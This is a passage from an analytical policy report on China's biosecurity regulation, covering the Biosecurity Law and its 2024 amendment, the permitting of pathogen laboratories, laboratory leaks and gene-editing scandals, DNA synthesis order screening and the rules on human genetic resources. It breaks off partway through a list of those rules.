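The South China Morning Post's *Legal experts urge people to take new Chinese biosecurity law seriously* reports a prison term of three to seven years for especially serious cases of illegally sending genetic resources abroad or illegal human genetic engineering. The maximum for less serious cases is three years. The genetic engineering offence, which covers embryos, closes the legal gap that He Jiankui's experiment revealed.

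None of the three offences targets research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. In October 2020, some legislators asked for more criminal provisions in the Biosecurity Law, but the drafters replied that the criminal code already covered threats to public safety and public health. Prosecutors would have to rely on those more general crimes to charge anyone over such research.

### What changed in April 2024

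The 2024 amendment made a narrow change, transferring responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health ministry. The change appears in articles 54, 56 and 57 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The legislature passed the amendment together with changes to laws on agricultural technology and the protection of minors.

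The change completed a reorganisation that the Party and the State Council had announced in March 2023. A State Council order of March 2024 made the same transfer in the regulation on genetic resources. In *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订*, the lawyers Gu, You and colleagues (2024) correctly expected the Biosecurity Law to be amended in the same way. The amendment to the law did not change the research tiers, and article 36 still divides responsibility for them among the three ministries.

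### The criticisms and the rules that followed

Haynes wrote in 2021 that the law looked "more like a strategy document or list of priorities", and Huang made a similar comparison. This is a fair description of the text, which orders ministries to create systems and standards but often does not specify what these should contain, and sets out no detailed laboratory safety procedures. The drafters left out the details deliberately. In October 2020 they called the law a foundation, said the details belonged in other laws and rules, and urged the State Council and its ministries to write them quickly. It is fairer to judge the law by the rules that the State Council and ministries have written since.

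Chinese authorities have issued many rules on medicine and disease. The science ministry issued detailed rules on genetic resources in 2023, and the health ministry published a revised version on 11 November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). The State Council's *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025) regulates clinical research on new biomedical technologies, defined as techniques that work on human cells or molecules and that doctors in China do not yet use. Legislators have also updated two older laws. One covers health checks at the border, as reported in China Daily's *Amendment to improve health, quarantine measures* (2024). The other is the 1989 law on infectious diseases, and China Daily also reported the adoption of its revised version.

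| Subject | Related articles | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human genetic resources | 53–57 | Detailed rules issued in 2023 and revised in November 2026 |
| Clinical research on new biomedical technologies | 40 | State Council regulation in force since 1 May 2026 |
| Health checks and quarantine at the border | 23, 24, 31 | Amended law in force since 1 January 2025 |
| Disease monitoring and reporting | 27–30 | Revised law adopted in April 2025 |
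| Standards and lists for the research risk tiers | 36 | Unclear whether issued |
| State Council regulation on biotechnology research safety | 34–38 | Unclear whether issued |

Haynes also questioned whether the law would have prevented the events that prompted it, and these rules partly answer that doubt. Someone who repeated He's experiment today would face a specific crime and a detailed regulation. The answer is less clear for Covid-19, because China had rebuilt its disease warning system after SARS, and Haynes notes that it still failed to work as expected in the first days of the pandemic. The new reporting duties will help only if local officials pass on bad news.

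Haynes observed that the enforcing body varies with the offence and that the law provides no central oversight of penalties. Article 74, for instance, gives local health, science and agriculture departments power over the same offence "pursuant to the division of duties", which could leave each waiting for another to act. The health ministry now has clear responsibility for genetic resources and clinical research, but no similar change has settled who leads on other biotechnology research.

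The least serious criticism of the law is that its term *shengwu anquan* blurs accidents and misuse. Haynes and Huang point out that Chinese scientists have a narrower word for biosecurity, *shengwu anbao*, but treat it as a branch of the broader term. Haynes doubts that the terminology will change regulation much, and the law's text supports that view. Article 50 requires emergency plans for leaks, article 49 requires precautions against theft, and a separate chapter bans biological weapons.

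The State Council regulation on biotechnology research safety matters far more, because it could specify which projects need approval, which need only filing and which ministry decides. If neither the regulation nor the lists under article 36 exist, the permission requirement in article 38 has little practical effect. Dangerous research would still be regulated in part, because pathogen laboratories need approval or filing under article 44, and experiments on highly pathogenic microbes need separate permission under article 46. Regulation would be weakest for work outside those laboratory rules, such as engineering a microbe that is not yet on any official list of pathogens.

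## Control of pathogen laboratories and risky experiments

China's rules for pathogen laboratories are older and much more detailed than the Biosecurity Law. The State Council issued its regulation on laboratory biosafety in November 2004, a few months after the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. Xue and Shang, in *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, credit that leak with speeding up the rules. The regulation requires separate permission for the laboratory, for the experiment and for moving the microbe.

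### How a laboratory gets permission

The regulation sorts microbes that can cause disease in people or animals into four classes. Class 1 covers those that cause very serious disease, and any that have not yet appeared in China or that the government has declared eradicated. Class 2 microbes cause serious disease and spread fairly easily. Under Chinese rules, microbes in these two classes are "highly pathogenic". Class 4 microbes do not normally cause disease.

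Laboratories have their own scale, which runs in the opposite direction, from level 1, an ordinary teaching laboratory, to level 4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous agents. The health ministry's list of human pathogens, reissued in its gazette in 2023, connects the two scales by setting a minimum laboratory level for each kind of work. Xue and Shang explain that the first list, from 2006, set separate levels for growing a virus in cells, infecting animals, handling uncultured samples and handling inactivated material. A hospital may therefore be able to test a patient's swab in a laboratory that isn't allowed to grow the virus from it.

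The table shows who decides on work with human pathogens. The agriculture ministry and its local offices do the same for animal diseases.

| Decision | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the laboratory | Filing with the city authorities | Consent of the health ministry, environmental approval and national accreditation | Same as level 3 |
| Class 1 experiments | No separate approval, but only work that the list allows at this level | Health ministry | Health ministry |
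| Class 2 experiments | Same as for class 1 | Provincial health authority | Health ministry |

Approval of experiments follows the National Health Commission's *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (2025), in force since July 2025. Suppose a level 3 laboratory wants to grow a class 2 virus:

1. The laboratory assesses the hazard and writes operating procedures, protective measures and an emergency plan.
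2. The biosafety committee of its parent institution reviews the proposal.
3. The laboratory applies to the provincial health authority, enclosing its accreditation certificate, staff training certificates and equipment lists.
4. The province decides, and reports any approval to the health ministry within ten working days.
5. When the work ends, the laboratory destroys the microbes or sends them to an official culture collection, and reports its results to the province.

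For class 1 microbes and all work with highly pathogenic microbes at level 4, the province only checks the paperwork. The ministry then convenes experts, who have no fixed deadline, and decides within ten working days of receiving their opinion. The same measures require the ministry to explain any refusal in writing. They also let officials shorten the procedure and designate extra laboratories during a public health emergency. That is sensible when hospitals urgently need tests, but it relaxes the checks when many laboratories are handling an unfamiliar pathogen.

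Moving a highly pathogenic sample requires a transport permit. The province issues the permit for journeys within its borders, and the health ministry decides on journeys between provinces or abroad. At least two people must escort the sample, and they may not take it on a city bus or urban railway. If it leaks or goes missing, they must report this within two hours.

### What the revisions changed

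The State Council has revised the regulation three times, most recently in 2024. In 2018 it abolished the certificate that level 3 and 4 laboratories needed before they could work with highly pathogenic microbes. These laboratories still needed accreditation and approval for each experiment. The health ministry's 2006 procedures kept a chapter on the abolished certificate until the 2025 measures replaced them.

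The 2024 revision was part of a general tidying of 21 regulations. According to ChemRadar's *China Reforms Labor Safety Regulations to Enhance Protection Against Occupational Poisoning* (2024), the premier signed the order on 6 December 2024 and it took effect on 20 January 2025. The State Council made four changes that matter here:

- The health ministry, instead of the science ministry, now decides whether an institution may build a level 3 or 4 laboratory.
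- Level 1 and 2 laboratories may do highly pathogenic work if the list allows it at their level. The 2004 text had barred them from all such work.
- Animal experiments with these microbes must take place at the level the list sets for them.
- Culture collections may supply highly pathogenic samples to a laboratory that has only filed with the city authorities. Previously it needed an approval for the experiment.

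The revision therefore matches controls more closely to the risk of each task. Work with an inactivated virus, for example, hardly needs a level 3 laboratory. But dangerous samples can now lawfully go to laboratories that no national body has accredited, so safety depends more on the accuracy of the list and on local inspectors.

The revision did little to strengthen penalties. The regulation still sets no fine for an unapproved experiment at level 3 or 4, and neither does the Biosecurity Law. The same order did raise the maximum fine for small-scale illegal dealing in audio and video recordings, from 50,000 to 250,000 yuan.

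### Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter microbes in ways that could make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines. This can help identify dangerous strains early, but an accident could release a microbe more dangerous than any found in nature.

Neither the laboratory regulation nor the 2025 measures treat this work as a separate category. Approval depends on the microbe and the type of procedure, not on what the researcher hopes to create. An experiment to make bird flu spread between mammals would need approval because highly pathogenic bird flu is in class 2. An experiment that starts with a mild virus might need only a level 2 laboratory and no approval, even if it could produce a far more dangerous one.

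Two provisions of the 2025 measures narrow this gap. The first requires a laboratory that plans to work with an unlisted microbe that is, or may be, highly pathogenic to assess the danger, propose a safety level and apply to the health ministry. This would cover some engineered microbes. The second requires level 3 and 4 laboratories that want to use new techniques on highly pathogenic microbes to ask their biosafety committee and then a national expert committee, and they may proceed only if the experts approve. Both provisions are weak because they rely on the laboratory to recognise that its work qualifies. The second also does not cover familiar techniques used for a dangerous aim.

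Ethics review adds another check. Rules that the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023 require institutions doing sensitive research to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review the committee's decision for a short list of high-risk work, which includes creating new species with major effects on health or the environment and altering the genes of human embryos in basic research. The list does not include making an existing pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. A committee could still object to such a project, but outside experts would not automatically review its decision.

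The Biosecurity Law's risk tiers could fill the gap if ministries have issued the necessary lists. The science ministry's earlier attempt, its 2017 measures on biotechnology research, was weak because it lacked effective penalties, as Xue and Shang point out. Huo, Wang and Li (2025), in *Research on legal regulations of biosafety in the development of modern pathogenic microorganism technology*, still found that the law lagged behind gene editing and synthetic biology, including in how it assesses risk. Chinese specialists make much the same criticism as foreign ones.

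### Inspections and everyday practice

County, city and provincial health authorities inspect laboratories, so the quality of inspection probably varies with local staff and budgets. In November 2025 Shandong's provincial health commission issued a guide for checking level 1 and 2 laboratories on site, covering their management, facilities, technical ability and daily operation. This suggests that at least one large province expects inspectors to visit lower-level laboratories and not just file their forms, though the guide doesn't show whether the visits take place.

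Evidence on practice is patchy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on the current status of biosafety management*, questioned staff at 71 medical laboratories in one district of Chongqing in March 2023. Only 37.6 percent held a certificate for passing biosafety training. Most of these laboratories were not places where anyone would engineer a virus, and one district cannot represent China. But laboratories of this kind would be the first to receive a new pathogen, in a patient's sample.

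The problems extend beyond small laboratories. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Status and Prospect of Management Policy and System*, identified shortcomings in the supervision of high-level laboratories, the standards they follow, the responsibility of their parent institutions, and staff entry requirements and training. Both work at a centre under the Chinese government, which makes their criticism more credible.

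National figures are not readily available for how many pathogen laboratories officials have inspected since 2021, how many failed, or what penalties followed. Without them, it is impossible to calculate a violation rate or tell whether safety is improving. The public record of enforcement consists largely of accidents and scandals.

### The SARS and brucellosis leaks

In spring 2004, two researchers at the national disease control centre's virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently in separate incidents. One was a graduate student who travelled home to Anhui province while ill. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to others. WHO counted nine cases in all. Officials closed the institute and quarantined hundreds of contacts, which stopped the outbreak.

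Investigators traced the infections to virus that staff had taken out of the high-security area, believing it was inactivated but without properly checking. In July 2004 the health ministry announced penalties for five officials, and the centre's director resigned. The regulation followed in November. The authorities also told the public about the infections. In this case the system worked reasonably well once people were ill.

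The brucellosis leak in Lanzhou was much larger, though less deadly. Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of livestock that causes fever and joint pain in people and can become chronic, but rarely spreads from person to person. Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, an animal vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust carried live bacteria. The wind blew them towards a nearby veterinary research institute, where staff and students began testing positive in November.

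The city announced infections in December 2019, but the full scale emerged slowly. By mid-September 2020, Lanzhou's health commission had confirmed 3,245 positive results among 21,847 people tested. The total passed 10,000 by the end of November. Authorities withdrew the factory's vaccine production licence in January 2020 and disciplined eight people. The factory apologised, and compensation payments began in autumn 2020.

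The leak came from a factory, not a research laboratory, and the 2004 regulation defines laboratory work mainly as research, teaching, testing and diagnosis. A working disinfection system and someone to check it would have prevented the leak, but strict licensing of experiments might not have. The leak matters for catastrophic risk because it shows that a routine failure can expose thousands of people before anyone notices. A bacterium that spread between people could have gone much further in those three months.

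### He Jiankui and the hidden death in Shanghai

He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the group had forged ethics review documents.

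The prison sentence shows that China will punish a well-known scientist severely. But it came after worldwide condemnation, and prosecutors had to use a law on medical practice because no specific crime covered the experiment. The new criminal offence fills that gap. The case also exposed how easily a forged document could get past a hospital, which the new offence does not address.

The Shanghai case tests whether ethics review improved. In March 2025, a six-year-old girl with a rare brain development disorder died days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment at Xinhua Hospital. The public learned of her death only in July 2026, when the journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch published an investigation based on documents and accounts from her parents, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026).

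The authorities had known much earlier. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports, citing *Science*, that the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority after the death, but the lead scientist, Qiu Zilong, faced no public sanction. In February 2026, Qiu's team published a paper in *Nature* that did not mention the girl.

On 13 November 2026, Shanghai's investigative task force published unusually detailed findings. The girl's family approached Qiu in July 2023 and paid about 5.3 million yuan towards the research, most of it to companies that made the viral carrier and tested it on large animals. The family also gave four researchers money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan, including 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor to the paper's first author.

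The review had failed at several points. The hospital's ethics committee asked for more evidence on toxicity but approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving it. In February a study in monkeys showed warning signs, but Qiu's team did not pass the report to the doctor in charge of the trial in time. The consent form listed serious complications but did not highlight the risk of death. Doctors injected the girl with the treatment on 24 March, and she died on 31 March. Two days later the ethics committee attributed her death to clots damaging small blood vessels, a complication of the therapy, and ended the study.

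| Person or institution | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Qiu and the paper's first author | Dismissal; five-year ban from state research projects and awards |
| Head of the clinical study | Removal from post; demotion by two grades; five-year ban on promotion, state projects and recruiting graduate students |
| Head of the ethics committee's office | Removal from that post and from Party posts; demotion by one grade |
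| Former head of the hospital's clinical research centre | Removal from Party posts; demotion by one grade |
| Chair of the ethics committee at the time | Serious Party warning |
| Two members of Qiu's team | Administrative warnings |
| Xinhua Hospital and Songjiang District Central Hospital | Administrative penalties of unstated size; formal reprimands; orders to correct problems |

These careers have suffered badly, but the task force announced no criminal charges. The legal grounds it named included Party discipline, the basic healthcare law, and rules on public employees and research misconduct. It did not name the Biosecurity Law, even though article 40 of that law requires ethics review for this kind of research. Five years after the law took effect, officials handled one of the most serious biotechnology scandals since He Jiankui mainly through other rules.

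The ethics committee approved the trial without evidence it had requested, yet its chair received one of the milder sanctions. That is a weak deterrent for other committees, whose members may find it hard to refuse a prominent colleague.

The trial did not need approval from the national drug regulator. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) explains that doctors at major hospitals could test certain new therapies after a local review, and that two more deaths in such trials came to light after July. Regulations in force since May 2026 restrict the trials to top-tier hospitals and impose tougher penalties. The hospital restriction would not have blocked this trial, since Xinhua is a leading hospital. The regulations are also meant to speed up research, and *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* praises their 20-working-day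 limit for approvals for encouraging innovation. Shanghai has begun a special inspection of such research, and publishing the results would show whether the failures at Xinhua were unusual.

The two gene-editing cases are indirect evidence about pathogen research, because neither put the wider public at risk of infection and pathogen research has its own approval system. They are still relevant because the approval systems for gene editing and pathogen research both rely on committees inside the institution proposing the work.

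### Reading punishment and silence

A published punishment proves that officials acted in that case, but it reveals little about how often they act. The number of cases the public hears about is roughly:

public cases = violations × share that officials or journalists discover × share of those that become public

A rise in published violations could mean worse safety, better inspection or more openness. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. Suppose one country has 20 serious violations, of which 10 are discovered and two become public, while another has only two and publishes both. Both countries have two public cases, although the first has ten times as many violations.

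How each case became public is more informative. The health ministry announced the SARS infections and the Lanzhou authorities announced the brucellosis, but people outside the facilities were already ill, which made both leaks hard to conceal. Foreign journalists and He Jiankui's own videos made his experiment public. In Shanghai, officials had imposed a fine and kept quiet for more than a year, then dismissed the lead scientist less than four months after the press report.

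The Shanghai case is the best evidence that a lack of reported violations does not always mean compliance. It also shows that officials can enforce the rules without publishing penalties. But other hospitals learn nothing from a secret fine, and foreign governments cannot learn of a danger that might affect their own patients. The record also lacks minor accidents, such as a torn glove or an infection that did not spread. A country with many laboratories will have such accidents, so regular reports of them would be more reassuring than none.

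Covid-19 is the most important test of China's openness. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which allowed other countries to develop tests and vaccines quickly. WHO later set up an expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to study where the virus came from. Chinese scientists did not release genetic data from swabs taken at Wuhan's Huanan market until 2023, and WHO's director-general said they should have done so three years earlier.

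The group's June 2025 report listed material that China had still not shared despite repeated requests, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detailed information on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The Chinese government says it has shared what it has. The gaps affect the investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident, so they do not favour either explanation.

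The 2004 regulation requires laboratories to keep records of experiments on highly pathogenic microbes for at least 20 years, so any such records from 2019 should survive until at least 2039. Chinese inspectors can demand to see them, but WHO's experts cannot, so they have no way to check whether the laboratories followed China's own rules.

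## Screening of DNA synthesis orders in China

China's laboratory rules apply to people who hold dangerous microbes. They largely don't cover companies that make DNA to order, because a fragment of a virus's genome is not yet a virus. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), of Tianjin University, also point out in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that synthesis can now produce genes and microbes that are hard to place in any of China's four classes of microbe. They want China to check DNA at the point of sale and to rely less on lists of known microbes.

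### From order to delivery

A provider first uses software to compare the ordered DNA or RNA, and any protein it would encode, with a database of sequences of concern, most of which come from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. A match flags the order for attention but does not prove that it is dangerous. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by a US engineering biology consortium, explains that many sequences unique to regulated microbes are harmless, while some hazardous ones come from elsewhere. False alarms are therefore common, and staff have to clear them by hand, which adds to the cost.

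The provider also checks the customer's identity and legitimacy, which EBRC treats separately. To check identity, the provider confirms that the buyer is who they claim to be, using details such as a name, institution, address and email. EBRC recommends doing this for every order, which large providers can manage only by automating it. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider also checks legitimacy, which requires evidence that the customer will use the material safely and for a peaceful purpose. This evidence can include a research plan, publication record, internal approvals or the name of the institution's biosafety officer.

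An employee weighs the sequence and the customer together. A vaccine institute that orders a gene from the virus it studies will normally receive it. If the customer can't show a legitimate purpose, EBRC advises the provider to decline the order and, if it is highly suspicious, report it to law enforcement. EBRC also recommends keeping records of customers and orders for at least three years, mainly to help investigators if a crime follows.

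Wang and colleagues describe the result as an intelligent system of law enforcement, because a provider can hold up a sale before any official sees it. How well this works depends on the database, the matching software and the care staff take. Until recently, according to EBRC, providers had no way to measure how well their systems performed.

### Voluntary screening by BGI and GenScript

As of autumn 2026, China had no national rule requiring providers to screen DNA synthesis orders. Neither did the United States, according to ChinaTalk. Some of the biggest Chinese suppliers screen anyway, as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). BGI Bio-Solutions, part of the Chinese genomics group BGI, joined in 2017, and GenScript, another large supplier with Chinese links, is also a member. The consortium had about 40 members in 2025. Members agree to compare every order with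 a shared database of regulated pathogens and to check their customers, under a protocol the group last updated in 2024.

Membership in the IGSC is a promise to an industry group that depends on dues and voluntary cooperation. The group lacks a regulator's power to investigate and cannot make other companies join. A Chinese member that left or relaxed its checks would lose some reputation but would not break any Chinese screening rule.

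Commercial pressure both discourages and encourages screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, finds that the main cost of screening is checking customers, which gives companies that skip it a price advantage. But some customers prefer a provider that screens. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Wang and colleagues expect the same incentive to reach multinational suppliers operating in China.

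### Where the 34 and 80 percent figures come from

Discussions of China and screening often rely on the figures that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and that IGSC members hold about 80 percent of the world's capacity. The 34 percent figure is recent and fairly solid if read narrowly, but the 80 percent figure is old.

ChinaTalk published the 34 percent figure in 2026. The closest match is IFP's June 2026 count, which puts China at 33 percent of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, ahead of the United States at 25 percent and the European Union at 11 percent. The one-point difference is about two companies, so the figures effectively agree and may well have the same origin.

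A wider count, the Global DNA Synthesis Map, places China second and India third by number of custom synthesis companies, according to Manifund's funding proposal *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*. China therefore seems to lead in companies that make whole genes but not in DNA suppliers overall. IBBIS, a Swiss-based non-profit that develops screening tools and standards, launched the map on 9 December 2025. Shaw's *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines* (2025) reports that it has data on over 1,000 companies in 81 countries and also covers networks of third-party vendors. Zakaria and colleagues put the number of known providers on it at more than 700. Applying the 34 percent to all 700 would give about 240 Chinese companies, whereas IFP's count implies about 66 that make gene-length DNA.

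The 80 percent figure dates from 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* attributes it to the IGSC, which was estimating its own members' share of commercial gene synthesis capacity and has an interest in looking comprehensive. BGI joined the same year, so it is unclear whether the estimate includes it.

Later writers have also changed what the number means. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, restated it as a share of the market and inferred that about one in five orders probably goes unscreened. That inference holds only if orders are distributed in proportion to capacity, every IGSC member screens every order and no other company screens any. The last assumption is almost certainly wrong, because Zakaria and colleagues found 69 providers with publicly identifiable screening,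 which is more than the IGSC has members.

| Figure | What it measures | Year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 or 34 percent | China's share of providers, probably of gene-length DNA only | 2026 | Counts a giant and a start-up equally |
| Second place | China's rank by number of custom synthesis companies | 2025–26 | Gives no indication of their size |
| 80 percent | IGSC members' share of gene synthesis capacity | 2017 | Old, and the group's own estimate |
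| About 10 percent | Share of known providers with publicly identifiable screening | 2026 | Misses companies that screen without advertising it |

The share of providers that screen can differ greatly from the share of orders that are screened. Suppose a country has 34 providers, one of which fills 10,000 orders a month while the other 33 fill 100 each. If only the large one screens, 3 percent of providers screen, but 75 percent of orders are screened. China may be similar, since two of its biggest suppliers screen, but companies rarely disclose how many orders they receive.

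GII's *DNA Synthesis Market*, a commercial forecast, puts North America's share of the market by value at about 55 percent in 2025, although the United States has only a quarter of gene-length providers. The forecast covers short DNA as well as genes, and it probably counts sales by the customer's location. None of these figures can be taken as China's share of the world's orders, let alone its share of the dangerous ones.

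ChinaTalk considers the share of orders screened a more accurate measure of progress than the share of providers that screen, because many small companies can distort the provider figure. The share of orders is the better measure of how much ordinary trade is screened, but not of how easily a determined buyer could avoid screening.

### What articles 39 and 63 require

Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law is the provision closest to synthesis screening. Buyers and importers of "important equipment" or "special biological factors" on a control list must register the purchase, so that officials can trace the item, and report it to the relevant ministries. Individuals may not buy or hold listed items. Both terms could plausibly cover synthesis. A benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, is equipment, and the law's definition of biological factors includes biologically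 active substances as well as microbes and toxins.

Chinese regulators have written similar lists before. The export control list of 2002, reproduced in China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents and Related Equipment* (2015), included genetically modified organisms containing sequences associated with the pathogenicity of listed microbes, so it already covered genetic content as well as named species. China's General Administration of Customs' *海关总署公告 2022 年第 26 号* (2022), a list of goods for health inspection at the border, cites the Biosecurity Law and includes nucleic acids for medical or life-science use. Newer customs rules, in force since 1 August 2026, set the level of checks on pathogens, human tissue and biological products according to risk. But a customs code shows only that a parcel contains DNA, not what the DNA encodes.

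Even with a control list, article 39 would not amount to screening. It requires buyers to register their purchases, and article 78 sets fines for those who fail to do so. Neither article requires the company that makes the DNA to examine the sequence, question the customer or refuse the order. Registration would help investigators trace a purchase and might deter some buyers, but article 39 does not say whether buyers must register before delivery, so an official might see the record only after the DNA had arrived.

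The list probably does not exist. No ministry appears to have published one under article 39 in the five and a half years since the law took effect, and the 2024 amendment kept the article without resolving the matter. Wang and colleagues cite the tracing duty in support of screening but do not mention a list. Officials could have an unpublished list, but buyers can hardly register items they don't know are on it. Until a ministry publishes a list that includes synthetic DNA or synthesisers, article 39 has little practical effect on this trade.

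Article 63 is broader in some ways. It requires ministries and military bodies to monitor and investigate the import, export, acquisition, manufacture and transfer of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons. ChinaTalk quotes Article 63 as an example of a section that could plausibly be read as calling for screening.

That reading is generous, because article 63 gives duties to officials, not companies. A provider that checks nothing therefore does not violate it, although officials who neglect their duties can face sanctions under article 72. A piece of DNA is also not clearly an organism, a toxin, equipment or a technology. Ministries could settle this by naming sequences in the lists that article 62 requires them to publish of items usable for bioterrorism or biological weapons.

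The law gives a ministry enough authority to require screening. Besides using the lists, the ministry could apply article 35, which makes institutions responsible for the safety of their own biotechnology work, and specify that a company selling DNA must screen orders to meet this responsibility. Until a ministry creates such a duty, it would be unfair to accuse a Chinese provider of breaking it.

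### Proposals from Chinese scientists

Wang and colleagues take a similar view of the law. They argue that screening would help companies fulfil their existing duties and give regulators early information about where risky sequences are going. They call for a study of risks along the whole supply chain, a Chinese database of risky sequences with its own software and technical standards, and a clear division of responsibilities. State research programmes helped fund the paper, but it is an academic proposal, not government policy.

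Wang and colleagues argue for a Chinese-run system partly because of pathogens and partly because of the reach of US law. The screening systems now spreading across the world mostly follow US guidance, under which providers check customers against American lists of restricted people and organisations. US export controls could therefore delay or block a Chinese laboratory's order. Wang and colleagues see this as a way for Washington to apply its law abroad with less open conflict over jurisdiction.

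The paper also raises concerns about sending order data abroad. Rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China in 2024 require companies to pass a security assessment before they send "important data" out of the country, but it is unclear whether DNA orders count. The paper proposes screening orders locally first, having regulators assess transfers of order data abroad, and letting customers complain about a platform's decisions.

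These worries are reasonable, though they apply more to some tools than others. IBBIS offers free, open-source software for checking sequences, and IFP notes that providers can run some free tools on their own computers. A Chinese company could use such software without sending its orders to a foreign server. It would still have to decide whose list of suspicious customers to use, and a Chinese system would probably differ most from an American one in that choice.

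ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, but it does not name them or the projects. This suggests some willingness to cooperate but is not evidence that Chinese providers have changed how they screen. Wang and colleagues also want China to take part in writing international standards. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025), an IBBIS presentation, describes the existing standard, ISO 20688-2, as an overview of the expected screening with few details.

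Another Chinese proposal relies more openly on voluntary action. *A soft law perspective on the governance of biorisks in synthetic biology* (Li, 2025) recommends non-binding rules that build on existing laws. Scientists would govern their own research with guidance from government bodies, and industry would regulate the uses of the technology under official supervision. For DNA orders, this might resemble the present IGSC system, but supervised by a Chinese ministry.

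Neither proposal clearly calls for compulsory screening. Wang and colleagues want a national system soon, but warn that strict or hasty regulation could hold back innovation. They also propose no penalty for providers that decline to take part, which is a serious omission. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced adequate coverage. The companies that a voluntary Chinese system would most need to include are also the least likely to join.

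### Whether China's identity checks would help

ChinaTalk argues that China may have an advantage in customer screening, the hardest part of the process, because it "already runs something close to KYC on most of its population". KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for checking who clients are.

The argument is sound for checking a customer's identity but much weaker for checking their legitimacy. A national identity number can confirm that a buyer is a real person using their own name, but not that they have a suitable laboratory or a peaceful reason for wanting a gene from a dangerous virus. A trained scientist with bad intentions would easily pass an identity check. Providers in other countries can also automate much of customer screening. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted screening cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least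 as accurate.

If China's health officials let DNA synthesis providers consult the laboratory approvals they issue, a provider could check whether a customer's institution has permission to work with the relevant microbe. That permission would be much better evidence of legitimacy than an identity card, but officials and companies would first have to build a secure way to share the approvals.

Neither system would help much with foreign customers, who generally have no Chinese identity number and whose laboratories Chinese officials do not license. A provider in China would have to investigate them much as a provider elsewhere would. Other countries most need China's help with leakage, in which buyers whom foreign providers have refused turn to Chinese ones, but China's advantage is smallest with these buyers.

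### The case for leakage

No national regulation in China requires DNA synthesis providers to screen orders. In practice, the gap in screening is smaller than this suggests, but nobody outside the industry can measure it. If BGI and GenScript fill most Chinese orders and screen them properly, then most orders are checked. A determined buyer could still have a choice of other suppliers among the many smaller companies.

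Foreigners can generally buy synthetic DNA from Chinese companies. Wang and colleagues describe companies in the United States, China and the European Union that have set up "gene factories" around the world and supply customers across borders. This does not show that a particular Chinese company would send a flagged sequence to an unknown buyer abroad.

There is no documented case of a buyer turning to a Chinese provider after being refused elsewhere, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Refused buyers would not need to choose China anyway, because most known providers worldwide have no publicly identifiable screening and the United States has no general screening mandate. At present, China is better described as one of many places with a gap in screening than as the country undermining everyone else's controls.

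This could change if the other large producers made screening compulsory. IFP argues that a single provider that doesn't screen would not defeat the whole system, and compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. A buyer who doesn't know which DNA providers screen takes a similar risk with every order.

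In IFP's model, screening provides almost no protection until more than 50 to 60 percent of providers screen, after which protection improves quickly. IFP sets a target of 80 percent. If every gene-length provider outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would reach 67 percent. Reaching 80 percent would require about two in five Chinese providers to screen. The result depends on buyers being unable to identify the companies that don't screen. Those companies are easier to identify if a country is known to have no mandate, but harder if some companies there screen voluntarily. In this model, China could not cancel the benefit of foreign mandates, but its smaller providers would considerably affect the size of that benefit.

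## Rules on human genetic material

China regulates human genetic material more like a strategic export than it does any other part of biology. It has required approval for sending human genetic samples abroad since 1998, though it doesn't require anyone to screen synthetic DNA. The approval requirement is part of its rules on "human genetic resources", the Chinese legal term for human samples that contain genetic material and the data derived from them.

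### Who needs permission, and for what

The State Council's 2019 regulation covers organs, tissues, cells and other material containing human genes, as well as data that people produce from them. It leaves ordinary medical treatment, blood donation, police work, doping tests and funerals to other laws. The health ministry fills in the details through implementing rules, which it revised in November 2026. The May 2026 draft of those rules under the State Council regulation sets out four main controls:

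- Foreign organisations, foreign individuals and institutions they control may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources in China, or send them abroad.
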